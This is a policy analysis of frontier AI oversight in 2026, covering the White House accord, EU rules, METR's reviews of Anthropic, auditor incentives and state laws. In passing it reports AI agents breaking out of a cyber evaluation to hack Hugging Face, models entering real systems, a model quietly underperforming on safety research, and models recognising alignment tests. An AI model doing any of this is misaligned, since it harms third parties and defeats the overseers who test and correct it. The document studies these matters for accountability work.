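Outsiders could confirm the outline. A named executive had given the reason, October passed without the release, and in November OpenAI brought out GPT-6.2 Astra, which UK AISI has tested. But as far as is publicly known, no outside body has reported results for GPT-6.1, and OpenAI has not said how far short it fell. That leaves several things impossible to check:

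- whether the standard was strict or the model unusually bad
- whether disappointing performance or cost also played a part
- whether OpenAI's staff went on using the model
- how much GPT-6.2 differs from it.

A single shelved model also can't show how often a company acts on its own warnings. When a company overrules its staff and releases a model, it has no reason to announce the disagreement. One apparent example was reported a day after the news about GPT-6.1. According to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, The New York Times, which had seen company emails, reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. Both stories can be true, because OpenAI tightened its rules after the break-in. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026),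 published in November, the company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

Anthropic provided a second case on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier. The pause supports the company's view that it can act responsibly without a binding rule, though the company can end it at any time. General release is also a late stage, as the limited preview of Claude Mythos showed.

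### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day after the news about GPT-6.1, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Meta signed although it was not among the five companies with CAISI testing agreements, while Microsoft, which has one, did not sign.

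The accord is two pages long, and one of those is for signatures. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models "should" set up four layers of controls and audits, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
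2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Some coverage made this sound compulsory. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes the text at length, says that the document "mandates" the layers. The accord's language is weaker. It ends by stating that the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. It also says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

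The accord contains no penalty for a company that ignores it. It gives the government no right to review a model and does not require companies to publish anything, including the auditor's findings. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The text also does not require a company to finish any check before release. It covers training and deployment, but a developer could launch a model and have the auditor look at it afterwards. The auditor only has to determine whether the controls "are operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass as long as they worked as designed.

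Much of this already existed. OpenAI's board had a safety committee, for instance, and both OpenAI and Anthropic used outside testers. The accord probably means more new work for companies that had done less, and it gives journalists and members of Congress a short list of commitments to hold all six companies to.

### Deadlines and the task force

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met administration officials. The White House then published the following commitments, as listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). SpaceX now takes the place of xAI, which has become part of it.

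| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that monitors safety, engage an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to check compliance |

These are dates for hiring people, announcing plans and holding meetings. No auditor has to finish an audit by any of them, and no company has to have its controls fully working by then. The White House used the word "aim" for the board meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so missing the meeting would not clearly break the commitment.

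The officials belong to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord.

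The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that its first decision was to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) cited a White House account that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

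Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of Clayton's deputies on the task force, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The group's leaders told companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They named no penalty, but officials had already shown with the export order against Anthropic that they could act against a company without a penalty in the accord.

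Early warnings could be the most useful part of the arrangement, since the incidents of 2026 often came to light weeks or months late. Officials would learn from them that a model had already misbehaved, but not whether the next one was ready for release. The task force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). That may make coordination easier, but it also puts the companies' own association between them and the people checking on them.

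### How commercial pressure works on a company that judges itself

The cost of a delay falls on the company at once, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people, and might never happen. Suppose that delaying a model costs B and removes a danger that has probability p and would do harm L. If the company would bear only a share s of that harm, it gains by releasing whenever

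p < B / (sL)

For society as a whole, the break-even point is B / L. If a delay costs $200 million and the company would pay for a tenth of a possible $100 billion harm, the company gains by releasing at any risk below 2%, but society gains only below 0.2%. These figures are invented, and the calculation omits the benefit users get from an earlier release, but it shows how honest managers with accurate tests could release a model that an outsider would hold back.

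The pressure probably has most of its effect earlier, when staff choose between versions or decide whether a test result is worrying. For example, Anthropic chose the more usable version of Claude Mythos 5 despite its slightly worse alignment scores. That choice only required staff to interpret an unclear result in the convenient way, without anyone deciding to accept a serious danger.

Competition also weakens companies' own release rules, because a company that delays a release can lose customers to one that doesn't. The escape clauses in the frameworks reflect that fear. If each developer may relax its rules when another does, the least cautious company can lead all the others to relax theirs.

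Investors add to the pressure, because Anthropic now has public shareholders who lose money if its models come out late. Its share offering on 19 November raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). On 18 November, the center had led the release of a statement criticising the company's risk-taking, which had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

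But it announced its pause eleven days after the offering, so companies do not always give in to the pressure. Companies also have selfish reasons to be careful. A model that breaks into a customer's systems is bad for business. The public is also concerned: in a September poll reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. These incentives work best against failures that customers would notice and trace to the company, and less well against rare disasters, which no company has yet had to pay for.

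An independent board committee helps if its members are willing to stop a launch. They still depend on the company's staff for information, and the accord does not define what makes a member independent.

### How the EU makes the same frameworks answerable to a regulator

European law keeps the company's framework but gives a regulator the right to read and act on it. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever their developers are based. It puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted with the European Commission's support, explains one way to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the duties.

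A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework much like the American ones, setting out levels of risk, the safeguards each level needs, and the people responsible. It must give the Commission's AI Office the full text and any later changes. For each model, it submits a report on its tests, its safeguards and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The company may not go ahead with the model if the risk is unacceptable by its own criteria. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases and for reports on serious incidents.

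The company makes the first judgement and can release a model without the AI Office's consent. But the office can demand documents, test the model, and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the act, but the proposal did not change these dates. There is little record to judge the system by, because enforcement began only four months ago.

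OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show another way that it meets the act's requirements. If one of the three full signatories now weakens its framework for European sales, it has to explain the change to an authority that can fine it. Americans may benefit when a company uses the same safeguards everywhere, but they have no right to see what it tells the AI Office. A developer can also release a model in the United States first and bring it to Europe later, or not at all.

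## Outside auditors and evaluators

The White House accord and the EU's code both call for outside checks on developers. An outsider can test a model, check that a developer followed its own rules, or judge whether those rules are good enough. Passing one of these checks is weak evidence of passing the others. For example, a developer could run every test its rules required and still miss a danger like the one in Claude Mythos 5.

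### Testing, compliance and adequacy

| Job | Question | Who does it now | What they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | What can the model do, and how does it behave? | CAISI, UK AISI, Apollo Research, METR | The model, often with some safeguards off, sometimes for only a few days |
| Compliance audit | Did the company do what its rules require? | METR staff working inside Anthropic; the auditors that the accord's signatories are due to engage by 31 December | Internal records, systems and staff |
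| Adequacy review | Are the rules, and the company's case that its models are safe, good enough? | METR, for Anthropic's risk reports; SaferAI, for published frameworks | Anything from public documents to unredacted reports and internal data |

A compliance audit is the closest of these to ordinary accounting. The auditor needs access to the company's records and must review them carefully, but can take the company's rules as given. An adequacy review requires someone who understands the models well enough to identify what the rules omit.

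METR, a nonprofit, now does all three jobs at Anthropic. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that the team's six members can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff and have company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

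The company says it uses this arrangement because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this information and tell the public what they concluded.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot of a broader approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which looked at the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. The evidence on what such agents can do included eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. In a progress report in June, METR (2026) argued for assessing a whole company periodically instead of each model once, at release. That would cover internal use and frequent updates. But a company could launch a model between assessments, so periodic checks cannot replace a decision about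 each release.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR published its assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers had seen only the internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had hired METR for the review before the company offered employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither. METR made changes in response to Anthropic's comments, but they did not alter its conclusions.

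The reviewers' best guess, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities, was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They had less confidence in the company's safeguards and alignment training. This roughly means they accepted the report's first claim, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Their view gives much less support to the later claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the harm.

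The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A conclusion based on limited capabilities becomes outdated quickly, because each new model is likely to be more capable. Anthropic lists sudden jumps in capability among the limits of its argument. The reasoning is also partly circular, because reviewers who rely on low capability need some assurance that the model was not sandbagging, and that assurance has to come from the alignment evidence that METR found inadequate. Having many kinds of evidence, including how the model performs in everyday use, reduces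 this problem but does not eliminate it.

METR had reached a similar conclusion before. In March, METR (2026) warned that Claude Opus 4.6 might have recognised alignment tests as tests. For that review, Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions and given METR five passages missing from the public version of its report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

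METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. An auditor limited to the company's documents would not have had that evidence.

### More access and more redaction

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on employee-like access. It agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. This disagreement matters because Anthropic's rules depend on noticing when a model crosses a threshold.

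Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

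The October reviewers saw one document, and Anthropic removed nothing from what they wrote. The November team saw far more, but readers have to trust much of its judgement. The November findings are still more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a developer's safety case, provided that METR is independent and competent. These conditions matter more as more of the evidence stays secret.

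Outside review can also help by making a company look at its own records again. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case in which a Claude model had entered a real system. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe.

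### When a company chooses its own auditor

An auditor whom the client chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. For AI evaluators, losing access to the most advanced models can matter as much as losing fees, because an evaluator without that access soon falls behind in its field.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

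Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison is weak on this point, because bank supervisors work for the government and the bank can't remove them.

METR's record counts against the harshest version of this criticism. It has repeatedly published findings that Anthropic had commercial reasons to dislike, and it disclosed its own social ties. But in each of these reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when METR concludes that the risk is high just as Anthropic is about to launch a valuable model.

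### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Unusually good evidence on how much an auditor's incentives matter comes from factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules already contained safeguards. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

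Even so, the system worked badly. Auditors and plants told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300 (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Taking the measurements cost more than that, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. In each region they randomly chose half of the plants for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

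1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
2. Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to pay for the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these repeats back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate the back-checks showed them to be.

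Towards the end, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system to compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks, and 29% of audits falsely put a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors in the new system reported readings 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher, which closed 50% to 70% of the gap. They were also 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant.

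The plants then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if the regulator learned how much they polluted.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly on plants in the new system. Personal integrity therefore can't explain the difference, and the same is likely true for AI auditors. A regulator that looks for honest evaluators but ignores who hires them may still get dishonest reports.

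### How far the Gujarat result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. They also introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Other evidence in the study suggests, however, that pay for accuracy helped on its own.

A central pool would be the easiest part to copy, since a public body could pay the auditors from a levy on developers. Random assignment would be harder, because there are only a few frontier developers and perhaps a similar number of organisations able to assess them. A regulator could still choose or rotate the auditors, so that a company could not dismiss one for an unwelcome report.

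Back-checks would work for claims that someone can test again. A second laboratory could repeat a cyber evaluation on the same version of a model, and METR in effect back-checked a factual claim when it discovered the miscounted survey answer. Back-checks would work much less well for the question METR faced in October, which was whether an argument rules out misalignment. No instrument measures that, and two competent reviewers could honestly disagree.

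It would be hard to pay AI auditors for accuracy, because catastrophes are rare and an auditor could be wrong for years before anyone found out. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme that might help, in which the overseer secretly changes something and checks whether the party being overseen reports it. An AI regulator could plant a known flaw in a model or a set of records and pay auditors according to whether they found it. This would reward auditors only for finding the kinds of flaw that regulators think of, but it would still improve on the current arrangements.

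Gujarat also had a regulator that could fine or close a plant if an honest report showed violations. The White House accord has no such regulator, so better auditors alone would not give companies the same reason to improve.

### Licensed verifiers in the House bills

Two House proposals from 2026 would make private AI auditing a regulated profession. In June, a group led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward one of them, a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor certified by CAISI. The IVO would check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate, and would report to CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

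The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte sponsored in the House in July, would have an ordinary third-party auditor check compliance once a year at developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would judge adequacy, but only at developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

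A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the IVOs. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that ignored its plan, lost its independence or used obsolete methods.

An IVO would get unredacted documents and access to staff and systems. Its work would cover the company's internal use of models as well as their release. It would report at least every six months, to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw the findings. After an unfavourable report, the bill sets this timetable:

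| Time after the developer receives the report | Step |
|---|---|
| Within 14 days | The developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations |
| Within another 7 days | The IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough |
| By day 30 | The developer sends Commerce the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted report |

If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case within 72 hours to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model. The consequences are less clear for lesser problems. The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond to a report. It sets no fine for rejecting a recommendation, and leaves the department to decide by regulation when corrective action is compulsory. A developer could release a model without waiting for a favourable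 report.

Unlike the Gujarat reforms, the bill leaves the most important conflict in place, because the developer still chooses its IVO. The department would write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. For the annual compliance audit, the bill itself bans payments that depend on the result, but a company that can hire someone else next time doesn't need such a payment to influence its auditor. The under secretary could order an extra assessment to validate earlier findings, which resembles a back-check. But every auditor in Gujarat knew that one reading in five would be checked again, while the under secretary would decide whether to order these assessments, and nothing requires a different IVO to do them.

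The rules for losing a licence partly make up for this. If a model that an IVO has verified turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the IVO loses its licence unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. That gives an auditor a strong reason to put its doubts in writing. The bill weakens this incentive by protecting licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. But the immunity may be necessary to get anyone to take on the work, since a small nonprofit could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster.

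### Objections and replies

A strict independence test shrinks an already small pool of auditors, because the people who best understand frontier models tend to have worked at the companies or to know people who do. The bill lets IVOs subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists. It also gives very large developers until a year after the department licenses the first IVO with capacity to take on a client before they must hire one. But a single such IVO would start that year for every very large developer. If others were not licensed in time, some companies would be unable to find an auditor and would face daily fines for not hiring one. Tying the deadline to the total capacity of licensed IVOs would avoid this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report on the market every year.

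**No agreed standards.** Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that someone could verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught it to game them.

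The bill gives the department 180 days to set minimum requirements for assessments and lets each IVO propose its own methods. Several approaches could then compete, but 180 days is very little time to settle questions that researchers have not. An IVO would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which requires estimating the benefits, a skill auditors do not usually have.

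Cotra's objection applies much more strongly to adequacy reviews than to compliance audits, which could begin with the rules companies already have. It is also a reason to worry about heavy redaction, because researchers can't improve methods without seeing the evidence.

Every outside team adds to the risk that a model or trade secret will leak, although much of a compliance audit doesn't require access to the model's weights. For compliance audits, the bill lets a developer require on-site review and restrict note-taking and copying. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which relies on company hardware, offers similar protection. Restrictions on IVOs must be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and an IVO must report any that materially limited its work. These measures reduce the risk, but an auditor who can't copy anything will find it harder to support a finding that the company disputes.

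The thresholds largely address the concern about cost to small firms, because start-ups would be exempt and pay nothing. If an IVO charged $10 million a year (an invented figure), three years of assessments would come to 0.3% of the smallest AI budget that the adequacy rules cover. But a small developer that builds a dangerous model cheaply would also need no auditor, and the under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling, more dangerous models could come from exempt developers.

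## State laws on frontier models

Illinois has already enacted a simpler version of the audits in the House bills. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), that made Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to regulate the safety of frontier models, and the first to require outside audits. Unlike the White House accord, the three states' laws carry fines. But they mainly require disclosure, and none lets a state examine a model before release or block its release.

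### Which developers the laws cover and what they require

All three laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including any later fine-tuning. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Unlike the federal framework, none of the laws exempts open-weight models.

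The laws also aim to prevent the same harm. They define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

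The table compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act as rewritten by a later bill, and Illinois's SB 315, officially named the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The California text is from GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the New York text is from the bill published by the New York State Senate (2026), and the Illinois text is from the Illinois General Assembly.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
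|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Standing document | Published safety framework, reviewed every year | Same | Same |
| Due by release | Published report on the model, with summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role | Same | Same, with the summaries in machine-readable form |
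| Sent to the state in confidence | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same | Same |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration | None | Every two years, plus a share of the state's costs | Every year, plus a share of the state's costs |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
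| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who sues for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

In all three states, a developer that learns of an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

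The framework is the kind of document that twelve companies had already written voluntarily. It must describe how the company sets danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it protects a model's weights and how it manages internal use. The laws leave the choice of thresholds and safeguards to the company, but require it to comply with its published framework and allow it to be fined if it doesn't.

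The company can still change the rule. It then has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could relax a safeguard, release a model and explain the change afterwards. Leaving the old version online in the meantime might break another part of the laws, which bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company follows its framework. Each company also decides when an update has changed a model enough to need a new report.

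Frontier developers with less revenue must publish a basic report on each model and report serious incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so. A well-funded start-up with a very capable model and few customers could therefore ignore both requirements without risking a fine under these laws.

### Why none of this amounts to a review

A developer must publish its report on a model "before, or concurrently with," deploying it. It does not have to send the state a copy earlier, so officials may first read the report on the day customers get the model. Under these laws, a system card like the one OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra on release day can serve as the report.

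The duty starts before public release. The laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's limited preview of Claude Mythos would probably count as deployment, because its partners were using the model to find flaws in their own software.

The confidential summaries of internal risks come closest to giving a state an early look at an unreleased model. A developer that uses such a model internally and assesses the catastrophic risk of doing so must send the state a summary. Officials might learn of a dangerous model months before customers get it. But the developer writes the summary, and the laws give officials no power to check it by testing the model.

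Under their registration rules, New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles licensing, but the laws give officials no power to reject a statement because a model is unsafe. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and officials can ask for more information. The penalty for operating without a current statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

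New York's office can also write rules requiring further reports, including copies of companies' frameworks. Such rules could make disclosure much more useful, but they would not give the state access to models.

Illinois's auditors check whether a developer has substantially complied with the law and its own framework. They can see unredacted documents, but the law does not expressly give them access to a model, and a developer does not need a favourable audit to release one. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. However, the developer chooses the auditor, as in the FRONTIER Act, and Illinois did not adopt random assignment of auditors or back-checks like those in Gujarat. The state receives a redacted copy of the report.

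If a company releases a model in breach of its framework, the laws provide for a fine but not a recall. A developer that barely qualifies as large has revenue of about $1.4 million a day, which is more than California's maximum fine for one violation. For the biggest developers, that fine is trivial. The EU's maximum fine for a developer that barely qualifies as large would be at least $15 million.

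The laws improve safety mainly by letting states sue companies that misdescribe their tests. California and Illinois also protect employees who work on serious risks and report violations or dangers. Large developers in those states must have an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Since officials can't inspect a model, a worried employee may be their best source of information. New York's rewritten act doesn't protect employees who report.

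### The stronger duties that lawmakers removed

California nearly enacted a much tougher law, SB 1047, in 2024. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, SB 1047 would have required developers to assess each model before release, use outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have sought an injunction, and fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat offences.

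Even SB 1047 would have left testing to the developer. It would have let the state sue over a dangerous release, but it would not have created a state laboratory to examine models before release.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He argued that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in high-risk settings. The first objection also applies to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later and which uses the same computing threshold. Under SB 53, however, California's technology department is to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

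SB 53 was itself weakened in September 2025, shortly before it passed. According to the committee's analysis, lawmakers made the following changes, among others, "to address opposition concerns":

- They dropped yearly independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had explained the late date as a way to let the young auditing industry grow.
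- They cut the highest fine from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.
- They limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.
- They made assessments of internal use confidential.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. It lists several trade groups that opposed the bill or wanted it amended, while Anthropic supported the bill.

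New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a bill that would have banned developers from deploying any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The developer would have judged whether the risk was unreasonable, according to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The ban was still a stronger duty than disclosure, because the state could have challenged a careless judgement in court.

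The ban was dropped during negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She said the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendments that replaced most of it on 27 March 2026. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York also lost an audit requirement, after months of talks heavily influenced by the industry.

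Illinois lawmakers kept the audits in their AI bill but delayed their start from 2027 to 2028, according to the news report *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The amendments also ruled out lawsuits by private citizens and clarified what auditors would check. They addressed concerns from Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency, among others.

Some of these changes had reasonable arguments behind them. An audit requirement is of little use until there are enough competent auditors, and a ban on "unreasonable" risk leaves developers unsure what a court will accept. But these arguments do not explain why California cut its fine by 90%, or why it stopped requiring reports of some dangerous incidents unless somebody got hurt, a change that mattered within a year.

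### The first serious incident fell outside SB 53

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cyber evaluation and hacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, told Pho that the veto was wrong.

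The definition of a "critical safety incident" makes the state's conclusion understandable. An incident counts if it fits one of four descriptions:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Developers lose control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

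The Hugging Face attack is not known to have killed or injured anyone, and attacking another company is not in itself deceiving the developer. The same reasons probably exclude Claude Mythos 5's attack on Python users. OpenAI later discovered that Astra had been quietly underperforming on safety research, which might fit the fourth description better if the behaviour was deceptive and increased the risk enough.

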